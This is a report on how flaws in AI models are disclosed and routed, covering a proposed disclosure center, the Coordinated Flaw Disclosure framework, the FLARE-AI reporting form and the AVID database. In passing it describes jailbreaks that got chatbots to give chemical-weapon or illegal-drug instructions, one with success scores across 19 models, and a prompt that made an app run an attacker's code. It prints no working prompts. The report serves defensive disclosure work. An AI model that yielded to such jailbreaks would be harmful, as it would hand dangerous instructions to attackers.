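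For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the embargo and help settle requests for more time. In the ransomware example, the second company might block the prompt on its hosted chatbot within days. Meta might need weeks to retrain its model, and the startup would then have to install the new version. If Meta asked for an extension, the center would have to weigh the interests of Meta's users against those of people who might want to know sooner. Longpre and Appel don't give a standard embargo length or a rule for granting extensions.

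Developers would still do most of the work on a reported flaw, including reproducing it, assessing its severity for their own product and trying to fix it. Each developer would also keep its own reporting channel, where finders could stay anonymous and track a case until it was fixed. Stanford HAI describes the center as "a sort of public clearinghouse" that would show both known flaws and developers' efforts to address them, which might embarrass companies that did nothing.

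### Host, budget and authority

In their summary, Longpre and Appel don't say who would host or pay for the center, or what it could do about a developer that ignored its messages. In April 2025 the team was in talks with partners about a pilot. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre later released FLARE-AI as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

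A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for an independent clearinghouse in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). It would check submitters' identities, grade jailbreaks on one scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish statistics on how long each model's developer took to fix jailbreaks. Participating companies would fund the bounties, which would solve part of the funding problem but make the clearinghouse partly dependent on the companies whose flaws it grades.

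Bieringer and colleagues also want an independent body, with regular audits to build trust. They reject insurance companies as hosts. They advise against a national government agency, noting that US funding for the CVE list, which MITRE manages, was about to run out in April 2025.

The budget would depend heavily on the number of reports. Bieringer and colleagues point out that handling a conventional security exposure takes time from engineers, security staff, lawyers and communications teams. Companies can manage this because such cases are fairly rare. Attacks on AI models can vary so much that the same procedure could overwhelm everyone involved. They propose making reports simple to file and machine-readable, with as little human inspection as possible. That would help with sorting, but somebody would still have to judge whether an unusual report was true.

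A center without legal powers would also have trouble with companies that don't reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a company's own record of known risks could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. The center would create such a record by dating every notice, which might push some companies to act but would also give them a reason not to join.

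### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Before the center could route a report, someone would have to decide whether the behavior it described was a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed a way to make that decision. Ghosh also co-authored the 2025 paper.

The framework covers bias and other failures that ordinary vulnerability disclosure leaves out. It defines flaws against the developer's description of the model, known as a model card. The card would state the model's *intent* (what it should do and how well) and its *scope* (its limits and known problems). Developers could exclude problems that they were unable or unwilling to fix in the next year. One sample card, for a malware detector, lists a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for customers with more than 100 devices. A worse rate on representative data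 would be a flaw. If the card listed a way of disguising malware as a known weakness, a report of that trick would be out of scope.

The same behavior can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had a detailed model card, with a base model from Mistral that other companies were meant to adapt and protect. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a company could reduce its reportable flaws by promising very little. Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw also counts violations of *implicit* policies, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving something off a model card.

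Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose becomes part of its scope even if the developer never planned for it. They don't specify how many users are enough, but if millions of people consult a general chatbot about their health, that use would presumably qualify, whatever uses its model card lists.

The framework also accounts for AI models making mistakes even when they work as intended. A spam filter that misses one email doesn't have a flaw, and a thousand missed emails may only mean that it needs more training data. A simple method that gets any message past the filter is much more useful to report. Some failures are so serious that one is enough. Cattell and colleagues don't think a single rule can separate these cases.

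A finder would submit sample inputs and the outputs she thinks the model shouldn't have produced. The developer would check whether the samples supported her claim, then compare them with the card. It could reject the report if the evidence was weak or biased, or if the behavior was out of scope. She could then appeal to an independent panel.

The panel matters because either side can mislead the other. A finder could pick 50 bad answers out of a million and present them as evidence of political bias. A developer could dismiss a real pattern by citing internal data that nobody else can see. The panel could ask to examine that data in confidence and then rule for either side. According to Cattell and colleagues, when a vendor rejects a report about ordinary software, the finder can only argue her case in public.

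Once the developer or the panel accepted a flaw, the system would store the samples and rerun them periodically to catch the flaw if it returned after retraining.

The framework's first trial was at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2024. Participants received a model card and wrote statistically supported reports, the developer's side responded, and a panel of independent experts handled disputes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) concludes that the event showed structured outside testing is feasible at scale. The event is weaker evidence that the panel would work, because a company that hasn't agreed to the process doesn't have to accept an unfavorable ruling.

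Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is mainly a procedure for one finder and one developer. It doesn't specify how other companies would learn of a flaw that one company has accepted, which is the job of the proposed center. The two would fit together reasonably well, with the center delivering reports and the panel settling disputes about them.

### The case for a center

The argument for a center is that flaws transfer between models, but finders don't notify every affected developer and developers don't pass on the reports they receive, whereas a neutral body would pass them on.

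#### Flaws transfer

There is good evidence that jailbreaks and hidden-instruction attacks transfer between models, at least when they work against a resistant one. But a behavior that transfers may not be a flaw in every product. A violent story may break the rules of a homework helper but be acceptable in a tool for novelists. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in *FLARE-AI* that defining a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behavior, and that others may dispute the ones they made.

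This is a minor problem for routing, because a developer that receives an irrelevant report can set it aside. It is more serious when the center publishes a list of companies with unfixed flaws and a listed company denies having any. CERT/CC left readers to judge DeepSeek's denial. A panel could do better, but it would have to judge contested questions such as whether a model is politically fair.

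#### Finders don't notify everyone

Longpre says some people who find a flaw tell no one or only one company, while others post it on social media to get credit first. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling out the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. These accounts come largely from the authors' own experience and conversations with other researchers, and they don't show what share of flaws goes unreported.

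Even if the problem is common, it may not require a new center, since a finder can already ask CERT/CC to contact the companies. At the 2024 workshop, Jonathan Spring, by then at CISA, argued that the existing system for software vulnerabilities should handle AI vulnerabilities too. McIlvenny largely agreed, saying that about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems wouldn't exist if developers had followed secure software practices. CERT/CC also had some experience with flaws in a model's behavior well before the 2025 jailbreaks. In 2019 it published a note on a way to get malware past Cylance's machine-learning detector, although that flaw received no CVE identifier.

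Bieringer and colleagues take the opposite view in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that attempts to adapt existing reporting methods to AI security are "doomed to fail". One reason is that AI companies often keep their models and training data confidential, which makes a report hard to verify or reproduce. With other software, outsiders can usually inspect the vulnerable part. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the flaw's underlying cause and demonstrating it on a different, public model. A trusted body would certify that the demonstration matched the original flaw.

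They also think existing databases collect the wrong information. Virtually all models have the same known kinds of weakness, so another report that a model can be tricked adds little. Databases would be more useful if they recorded which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and how. This is a good point about public databases, but it goes too far for jailbreaks, because a developer may know that its model has the general weakness and still need the specific prompt to defend against it.

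Most of these criticisms concern what information a coordinator should collect and how it should check that information, and CERT/CC could change both. It would have more trouble raising awareness, since *FLARE-AI* found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts did. But a new center would start out even less well known. The strongest argument for creating one is therefore that security coordinators don't take some kinds of flaws, such as bias in a hiring model.

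#### Developers don't pass reports on

There is little evidence of sharing between developers, but private sharing would leave few public traces. Some companies have signed a sharing agreement through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a clearer obstacle, the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A finder who signs one may not be free to warn other companies. Anthropic's separate program for cyberattack jailbreaks explicitly allows finders to do so.

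Sharing a flaw is less valuable if the recipient can't fix it. Google has said that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programs are not the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both can be true, since blocking a known class doesn't remove the weakness that allowed it. A warning would still be worth sending if it made an attack much harder, even temporarily.

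The lack of a permanent fix is a bigger problem for the embargo. Cattell and colleagues recount that researchers who made ChatGPT repeat its training data gave OpenAI 90 days before they published. Such a deadline works well if the vendor can finish the repair, but otherwise publication exposes a flaw that can still be partly exploited, while indefinite secrecy leaves the public uninformed. Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets", in which organizations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that developers share the cost of preparing data for the next round of training. But a dangerous prompt could wait weeks for release while people were already using it, so the center would still need a fast route for urgent cases.

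#### A neutral body would pass them on

A center has no competing product to protect, so it has less reason than a developer to withhold a report. But it would hold unfixed flaws from many companies in one place. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, told Cybersecurity Dive that centralizing unpatched vulnerabilities creates a "juicy target for adversaries". She was talking about a US government plan to collect software flaws in VINCE, but the danger may be greater with jailbreaks. Turning a software bug into an attack often takes skill, but a thief could paste a stolen prompt straight into a chatbot. Stolen prompts might also stay useful for longer, because many AI flaws have no lasting fix.

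FLARE-AI avoids part of this risk by not keeping reports centrally. The finder creates the report and chooses who receives it. But a service that keeps no reports can't do much of what a center is for, such as managing an embargo, detecting that two finders have reported the same flaw, or checking a year later whether the flaw has come back.

A center would make a single successful break-in much more useful to a thief, although the risk of theft already exists because developers hold flaw reports in their own systems. The center could limit the damage by storing the exact prompts separately from the descriptions and deleting them once nobody needed them for testing. Even so, companies would be trusting the center to protect information about their unfixed flaws, and a single leak might make them stop.

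## FLARE-AI, a form that sends one report to many recipients

The researchers who made the 2025 proposal called for a standard report and a center to pass it on. So far they have built the report. FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source web form that turns a finder's answers into one file and can send it to several developers, security bodies and databases. Zhu and colleagues released it as a demo on July 1, 2026. It handles intake and some routing, but other bodies still have to check the reports, publish them and advise users.

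### The survey of 12 reporting schemes

To design the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report an AI flaw or incident. Among AI developers, Anthropic and Google each run one and OpenAI runs two. CERT/CC and CISA also run one each. Four others, MITRE ATLAS, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, collect cases from many companies. Mozilla runs a bounty program for AI flaws called 0DIN. The last is a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Some governments use it internally, but the public can't submit reports through it.

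The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Security researchers in the group used early prototypes to report flaws they had already found.

Five problems recurred. Finders often don't know which channels exist and struggle to tell what each one accepts. The forms collect different information, recipients rarely share what they receive, and most schemes give no guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

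A finder who reads the rules can still send a report to the wrong place. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability program accepts only three and directs complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Only three of the 12 schemes let finders stay anonymous: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.

The forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's. Longer forms help recipients sort reports, but people are less likely to finish them. Developers told the team they need to know the model, version, route of access and location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Yet most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published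 the flaw or is about to. Recipients consider this critical to deciding which reports to handle first.

Eight of the 12 schemes have a process for sharing reports with other organizations. Three of the eight belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which each accept reports only about their own systems, and developers seem to share little with competitors. The other five take reports about any company's systems, but the public can't use one of them, the OECD framework.

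The survey covers the best-known schemes. The team looked at most of the forms between July and September 2025, so some details may be out of date.

### How a submission works

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can report it through FLARE-AI. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

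The form uses the first two answers to sort reports into security incidents, other real-world incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. Our researcher answers no to the first question and yes to the second, so she is reporting a vulnerability. If people had already lost interviews because of a model that ranks job applicants, and nobody had attacked the model, the report would be classed as a real-world incident. FLARE-AI accepts all four kinds of report, including the bias reports that CERT/CC doesn't take.

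The rest of the form has six required fields, which cover the reporter's identifier, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Contact details are optional but encouraged, so that recipients can ask questions.

Other fields appear only when they apply. Because she has said that someone could misuse the flaw, she sees questions about what an attacker would want and need. She can also add steps to reproduce the jailbreak, figures on how reliably it works, evidence files and a session number that helps a developer find the conversation in its logs. When she selects a model, the form links to the policies that model may have violated. The team changed this section's label from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

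The form has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. Academic researchers had pointed out that a chatbot's flattery or subtle misinformation might do little harm to one person but a lot of harm across millions of conversations.

In the eighth and last step, she downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects the developers of the models she named, along with suitable coordinators and databases, and she can change the selection. It then sends the report to the recipients that have agreed to take part, through a direct software connection or an official email address.

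Like the tags planned for the proposed center, these suggestions miss any affected chatbot she hasn't named. She could add a company if she suspects its chatbot is affected, but otherwise someone else has to test more models.

The three opening questions can also produce misleading answers. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report about a researcher who extracted part of an OpenAI model through its API. The report is marked as involving real-world harm, although the researcher found the flaw by testing. A recipient that prioritizes actual harm might handle this report before a more urgent one. Coordination bodies had objected to the phrase "real-world" during the consultation, and the team replaced it with a question about whether harm has already occurred.

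### Reports involving child sexual abuse material

If the researcher answers yes to the third question, the submission stops. Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material may be a crime even when someone keeps it only as evidence of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning a person can be guilty without intending harm. Of the 12 schemes, only the AI Incident Database had guidance for such reports on its form, though Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

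FLARE-AI instead directs the reporter to authorities such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Child safety experts had suggested that the reporter give the evidence to the authorities and send a second report, without the material, through FLARE-AI. That second report might have no free-text boxes and record only that a particular model had produced material of this kind.

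The team chose the stricter option and blocked these reports entirely. This protects reporters and recipients from handling illegal files, but it also stops FLARE-AI from warning other developers. Image and video generators are especially prone to this failure, and a method that works on one may well work on another. Developers of the other generators would have to learn about the method from the authorities or the person who found it.

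### Thirty fields or six

The table shows how much form-filling it can take to report a flaw in several companies' chatbots. It uses the survey's figures for four recipients our researcher might want to reach.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
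| All four separately | 30–31 | 49–68 | – |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

Someone filing separate reports has to complete 30 or 31 fields, while FLARE-AI requires 6, about 80 percent fewer. If they also fill in every optional field, the reduction is between 55 and 65 percent.

The number of fields in a form is a rough measure of the work it takes to fill out. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields but covers 11 kinds of information, because one text box can hold several. A reporter can also write her description once and paste it into each form, so the fourth report takes less effort than the first.

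A finder who submits a six-field report will probably have more to do afterward. CERT/CC's own form requires 13 fields, so its staff may write back with questions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients may need more information than a single form can reasonably collect. A finder who wants a bounty may still have to use the company's own program.

The full saving also requires all four recipients to accept reports from FLARE-AI. If CERT/CC were the only one connected, she would complete 6 fields there and another 17 or 18 on the three companies' own forms. Her total would be 23 or 24, a much smaller reduction from 30.

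### What a machine-readable report makes possible

FLARE-AI produces each report as a JSON file, a text format that labels every piece of information. It also offers JSON-LD ("linked data"), which adds standard meanings for the labels and links between pieces of information. A person reading an email can usually work out that "GPT-3.5-Turbo" is an OpenAI model, but a computer program may need that stated explicitly. A JSON-LD file identifies the model as software and can link it to its developer and version.

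This lets a developer's software open a case and send a report of a privacy flaw straight to the privacy team. A database can import the report without anyone retyping it, and researchers can count how many reports concern the same model. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses. The conversion may lose some information, because vulnerability reports often have no fields for the harm that an incident report describes. Small developers may benefit less because they have fewer people to set up automatic imports.

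A standard format can carry a false report to many places as efficiently as a real one. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) covers 55 CVE records that came from one repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws, yet the records had reached the US government's official vulnerability database.

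### The cost of easier reporting

Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says that FLARE-AI could be useful to many developers but warns of a flood of reports, many of them not serious (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). Software developers already have this problem. Some maintainers of open-source software have stopped accepting security reports because AI-generated ones overwhelmed them (Otto, 2026, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*). GitHub split its bounty program into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

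A bad report wastes more time when it goes to many recipients. If each recipient needs half an hour to dismiss a false report, one that FLARE-AI delivers to 12 companies wastes six hours. Having to fill out a dozen forms by hand discourages people from sending bad reports as well as good ones.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) that anyone can now find possible flaws with a language model, so the bottleneck has become deciding which ones are real. He doesn't think outside researchers can help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. If he is right, a tool that mainly increases the number of reports doesn't address the bottleneck.

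His argument is strongest for ordinary software, where maintainers can run the same AI tools on their own code. It applies less well to the behavior of AI models. A developer may not learn that its chatbot has encouraged someone's delusions, or that an employer's hiring tool has scored one group lower, until an outsider reports it. Someone still has to sort good reports from bad ones, though, and Longpre and colleagues don't describe any step where a person checks a report before FLARE-AI sends it.

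One solution would be to send security reports to CERT/CC first, so that one group would check them instead of 12. That would be slower for an urgent jailbreak, and it would depend on how many reports CERT/CC has time to read.

Duplicate reports also create extra work. Security researchers who tried the prototypes expected many near-copies with slightly different prompts or outputs, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning rather than exact wording. But FLARE-AI has no earlier reports to compare with new ones, so each recipient has to find the duplicates itself.

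### Why FLARE-AI stores nothing

FLARE-AI keeps no central archive, so an attacker who broke into its server would find no store of unfixed flaws. But every recipient has a copy of the report, so a report sent to 12 organizations is only as safe as the least secure of them. An attacker would still have to break into each organization separately to collect every report sent through FLARE-AI.

Because FLARE-AI stores nothing, it also has nobody responsible for follow-up. Suppose Anthropic blocks the jailbreak in a week, Google needs a month and OpenAI never replies. FLARE-AI has no case file showing who has answered and no coordinator to send a reminder. The researcher can say in her report that she plans to publish within 30 days, but no recipient has agreed to that date. Unless CERT/CC takes the case, she has to follow up with the companies herself.

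The technical appendix to *FLARE-AI* describes more ambitious features, such as a way for recipients to retrieve and filter reports, and status updates for the people who sent them. These features seem to require a server that keeps some records. Longpre and colleagues don't explain how the features would work with a design that stores nothing by default.

Knight compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a website that compiles users' reports of service outages. Both make reporting easy, but Downdetector is useful because visitors can see what others have reported. FLARE-AI has no public list of reports, so someone who wants to make a flaw public has to use a database such as AVID or publish it independently.

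### Who was consulted and who is connected

Most of the well-known organizations named in descriptions of FLARE-AI gave advice, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to receive reports. The 49 experts consulted included 14 university researchers, the largest group, and nine people from AI developers, the second largest. Twenty-three of the 49 came from institutions that also had an author on the paper. This overlap is understandable in a small field, but it makes the consultation less of an outside check than one with 49 unaffiliated experts would be.

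The consultation also missed several companies that would need to receive reports. Of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak notice, the team spoke to people at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but listed no one from DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral AI or X.

Longpre and colleagues name CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators, but write that only "several" had promised to connect to the routing system. A promise to connect doesn't mean that reports are arriving or that anyone will fix the flaws they describe.

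Only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports at launch, and Zhu and colleagues didn't name them. For other organizations, the demo produced a list of suggested recipients and a file that the finder had to download and send.

The clearest evidence of a working connection comes from Carnegie Mellon University, which named CERT/CC's VINCE as one of the pathways FLARE-AI connects to. Greg Strom, a software engineer at the university's Software Engineering Institute, did the technical work. But McIlvenny described the benefits in the future tense, so it isn't clear that CERT/CC had handled a case sent through FLARE-AI by then. The connection may also be less useful now that CISA takes its own cases through VINCE-NT.

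As of early December 2026, the team doesn't appear to have announced any other connections or published how many reports have passed through the system. The team could count deliveries without keeping the reports, and even a monthly total for each recipient would show whether people were using FLARE-AI.

### Who hosts it and who pays

The team doesn't seem to have named a permanent host or funder either. Longpre and colleagues put an early version of the form on Hugging Face in August 2025, and the current demo has its own website. The MIT AI Risk Initiative supports development, and the Software Engineering Institute contributed Strom's work. This help is valuable, but it doesn't provide a budget for running the service over several years.

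A form that stores nothing is probably cheap to run. Maintaining its connections to recipients is likely to cost more, because developers release new models and change their reporting channels. Recipients bear the largest cost, because they pay their own staff to read and investigate the reports.

Chowdhury's other concern is that reporting schemes need the backing of credible, authoritative organizations. Congress could provide some of that backing. On June 18, 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), and the House referred it to its science committee. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group had advised on the bill.

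The bill would direct NIST to set up a voluntary program for reporting and tracking AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. The program would include a national database, according to the House Science Committee's summary. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, NIST could build the system itself, modify an existing database, or work with colleges, research institutions or consortia. The last option might give FLARE-AI a public host, although the bill's sponsors haven't promised it that role. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

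FLARE-AI and the federal program wouldn't fit together perfectly. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the bill's lead sponsor, presents the program as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, while FLARE-AI is open to anyone who finds a flaw in any general-purpose system. A national database would also create a risk of theft, which FLARE-AI avoids by storing nothing, but it would make it possible to follow a flaw over time.

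### What nobody has measured

Longpre and colleagues haven't measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination, and they leave these questions to future research. The sessions with security researchers did lead to improvements in the form, such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the exact model. But the participants had agreed to try FLARE-AI, so their feedback can't show whether someone who now posts jailbreaks on social media would use it instead. It also can't show whether developers would fix flaws sooner if people reported them through the form.

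A fairly simple trial could answer part of this. Researchers could recruit finders who each have a flaw affecting several companies, and randomly assign them to use either FLARE-AI or the companies' separate forms. They could record how many affected developers each finder notified, how many reports were valid and how long the first useful response took. Measuring fixes would be harder, because somebody would have to retest every affected model repeatedly.

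The FLARE-AI paper acknowledges other gaps. The consultations mainly involved North American and European organizations, and FLARE-AI doesn't prepare the filings that regulators such as the EU's AI Office may require. The paper also leaves for later the problem of flaws that spread when one company builds on another's model. FLARE-AI can suggest Meta as a recipient for a flaw in Llama, but it has no general way to identify the companies that have built products on Llama.

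## The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a free, open-source catalog of failures in AI systems, the kind of public list that FLARE-AI lacks. Anyone can search it or propose an entry. Volunteers started it in 2022, and by March 2026 it held 740 reports. Most came from automated tests or other databases, and outsiders seem to have submitted only a few dozen.

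### A volunteer project

A small group built AVID's first website over the 2022 holidays and put it online in January 2023, according to AVID's *2023 in review*. Subho Majumdar, one of the founders, wrote in *Introducing AVID v0.1* that the database was starting with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports but would expand quickly.

The OECD's catalog entry *AI Vulnerability Database* mentions a plan to release version 1 of AVID by the end of summer 2023, but the work took longer. AVID has no records numbered 2024, and piwheels' *avidtools* lists only one release of AVID's programming toolkit that year. The next came in June 2025.

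The volunteers' parent organization, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), became a recognized US nonprofit in April 2023 and does a good deal besides running the database. In June 2023 it sent comments on AI audits and certification to the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy (Anderson, *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*). That year it was a community partner in a large public AI-testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference (Data & Society, *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*). It has also backed safe harbors for AI researchers (Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*). This work may have left the volunteers little time to add records.

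### Three kinds of harm, two kinds of record

AVID's original taxonomy sorts failures by effect into the domains of security, ethics and performance. A method of evading a malware detector would fall under security, a language model's gender bias under ethics, and a chatbot's tendency to name the wrong authors for a paper under performance. Each domain has categories and subcategories.

A second view, meant for developers rather than auditors, sorts the same failures by stage of work. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* lists six stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment. A bias from badly chosen training data could therefore appear under both ethics and data preparation.

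The database has two types of record. A report covers one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. A vulnerability describes a failure that recurs, and one or more reports can support it. One early vulnerability record, for example, is about gender bias in how the language model BERT completes sentences. A matching report gives BERT's result on one test of that bias.

AVID uses "vulnerability" more broadly than security professionals do. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the term includes unintentional failures such as biased or incomplete data, so it is closer to what Longpre and colleagues call a flaw. The early vulnerability records include attacks on malware detectors, crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, and a security robot that ended up in a fountain.

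### One record, field by field

Record AVID-2026-R0067 covers a jailbreak that works on 19 models from nine developers.

| Field | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Description | The jailbreak's name, and a note that it affects multiple models |
| Details | A paragraph on how it works and what it produces (instructions for making illegal drugs) |
| Metrics | A score for each of the 19 models |
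| Affected artifacts | The same 19 names, each labeled "model" or "system" |
| Impact | "Level 3: Significant Risk", and a classification of the technique |
| Report type | Measurement |
| Credits | Anonymous |
| Date reported | February 19, 2026 |

The scores and impact rating come from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program. The lowest score is 50, for one Meta model and one Mistral model, and the highest is 95, for Alibaba's Qwen Max. Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and X all reach 91. The scores show how widespread the flaw is, information that a finder with a single chatbot account lacks.

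The scores are harder to interpret because the record doesn't define them. A score of 95 could mean that the jailbreak worked 95 percent of the time or that the answer was 95 percent complete, and the record doesn't include the number of attempts. It also lists no model that resisted, so a reader can't tell whether 0DIN tested others. The labels are slightly inconsistent too, with Qwen Max and Qwen Turbo listed as "systems" but Qwen Plus as a "model".

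The tests are also fairly old. The models tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI released about a year before the record's date.

The record's biggest gap is that it has no field for what happened next. CERT/CC's note on the 2025 jailbreaks at least shows when most of the companies heard about them. The AVID record doesn't show whether anyone told the nine developers, whether they replied, or whether the jailbreak still works. AVID aims to include mitigation techniques where they exist, but this record lists none.

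The standard format described in AVID's *Auxiliary classes* has places for the developer, the deployer (the company that offers the model to users), references and credit, but it doesn't seem to have any for notices or fixes either.

### Four grades of evidence

AVID's *Base Classes* ranks reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An *issue* rests on one or a few examples. An *advisory* draws on several incidents but is still qualitative. A *measurement* adds data and a metric. A *detection* is a measurement that crosses a threshold set in advance or fails a statistical test.

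In the March 2026 version of AVID's *Database*, 595 reports are measurements, 125 are advisories, 15 are issues and 5 are detections. The detections all date from November 2022 and concern bias in small language models.

AVID's grades don't indicate how serious a flaw is. AVID classes an exposed database that leaked sensitive information as an issue, its lowest grade. Record AVID-2026-R0268 has a higher grade, measurement, though it shows that a Mistral model passed all 32 tests. AVID defines a report as an occurrence of a failure, but nothing failed in this one, so the number of reports in AVID is not a count of flaws.

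### The 2026 rebuild

In early 2026, AVID limited new entries to general-purpose AI. This scope covers generative models that anyone can download, hosted services such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tools developers use to build on them, and finished applications and agents. Majumdar argues in *What's New in AVID* that many serious failures now happen in the whole system rather than the model alone. In one of his examples, a malicious prompt makes an application for academics run an attacker's code.

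AVID kept its older records as "legacy" entries. The new scope would still cover a hiring tool built on a language model, but probably not the New York teacher-evaluation algorithm that AVID recorded in 2023.

The original taxonomy is now one of several in a library. Users can also sort records by CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, by MITRE ATLAS's list of attack techniques, or by a scheme of their own. Each label gives the taxonomy's name, a category and a subcategory. This lets a security team and a policy team classify the same record differently without having to agree on one set of categories.

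AVID also automated much of its data collection. Its toolkit can import CVE records from the National Vulnerability Database, case studies from MITRE ATLAS, and results from two testing programs, garak and Inspect. Another feature takes a web address and uses an AI agent to draft a report from the page. Majumdar added it because almost all early submitters had trouble with the long submission form.

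This makes reports easier to submit but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. If a web page exaggerates a flaw, the draft probably will too. Copied CVE records can also carry over errors, which is a real risk given that 54 AI-invented flaws reached the US government's database.

People can still submit a report through a web form or by proposing a change to AVID's files on GitHub. According to AVID's *Community*, the team reviews each report, credits the submitter and adds it to a new or existing vulnerability. AVID doesn't seem to have published its review criteria or promised that anyone will repeat the submitter's test.

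At the relaunch, AVID decided to publish new reports but no new vulnerability records for the time being, because the field hadn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This caution is reasonable, since even DeepSeek and CERT/CC couldn't agree about one jailbreak. But it means nobody combines related reports, so if the same weakness turns up in six models, AVID may have six separate entries and no page that connects them.

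### Where the entries come from

The rebuild began with 277 new reports, and Majumdar planned a new release every one to two weeks. By March 17, 2026, AVID had 707 reports with 2026 in their ID numbers. It isn't clear whether AVID has kept up that pace since.

The table sorts the 740 reports by their apparent source and by the year in their record number, which can be later than the year someone found the flaw. For example, many CVE records numbered 2026 date from early 2025.

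| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak scans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 511 | 511 |
| Copied CVE records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| 0DIN jailbreak tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| Companies' findings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Inspect evaluations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Other | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **All reports** | **5** | **3** | **0** | **25** | **707** | **740** |
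| **Vulnerability records** | **12** | **27** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **39** |

More than two thirds of the reports come from garak, a program that sends batches of test prompts to a language model and counts the failures. Each batch gets its own report, so AVID has 511 garak reports on just six models. Five of the models have 88 reports each and the sixth has 71.

AVID imported 92 CVE records and 66 0DIN reports. The 0DIN reports may be the most useful part of the database for anyone worried about flaws that transfer between models, since 52 of them have titles that refer to multiple models. Some of the CVE records have a much weaker connection to general-purpose AI. One is about Microsoft accounts, and another is about Vision Builder AI, a tool for industrial cameras.

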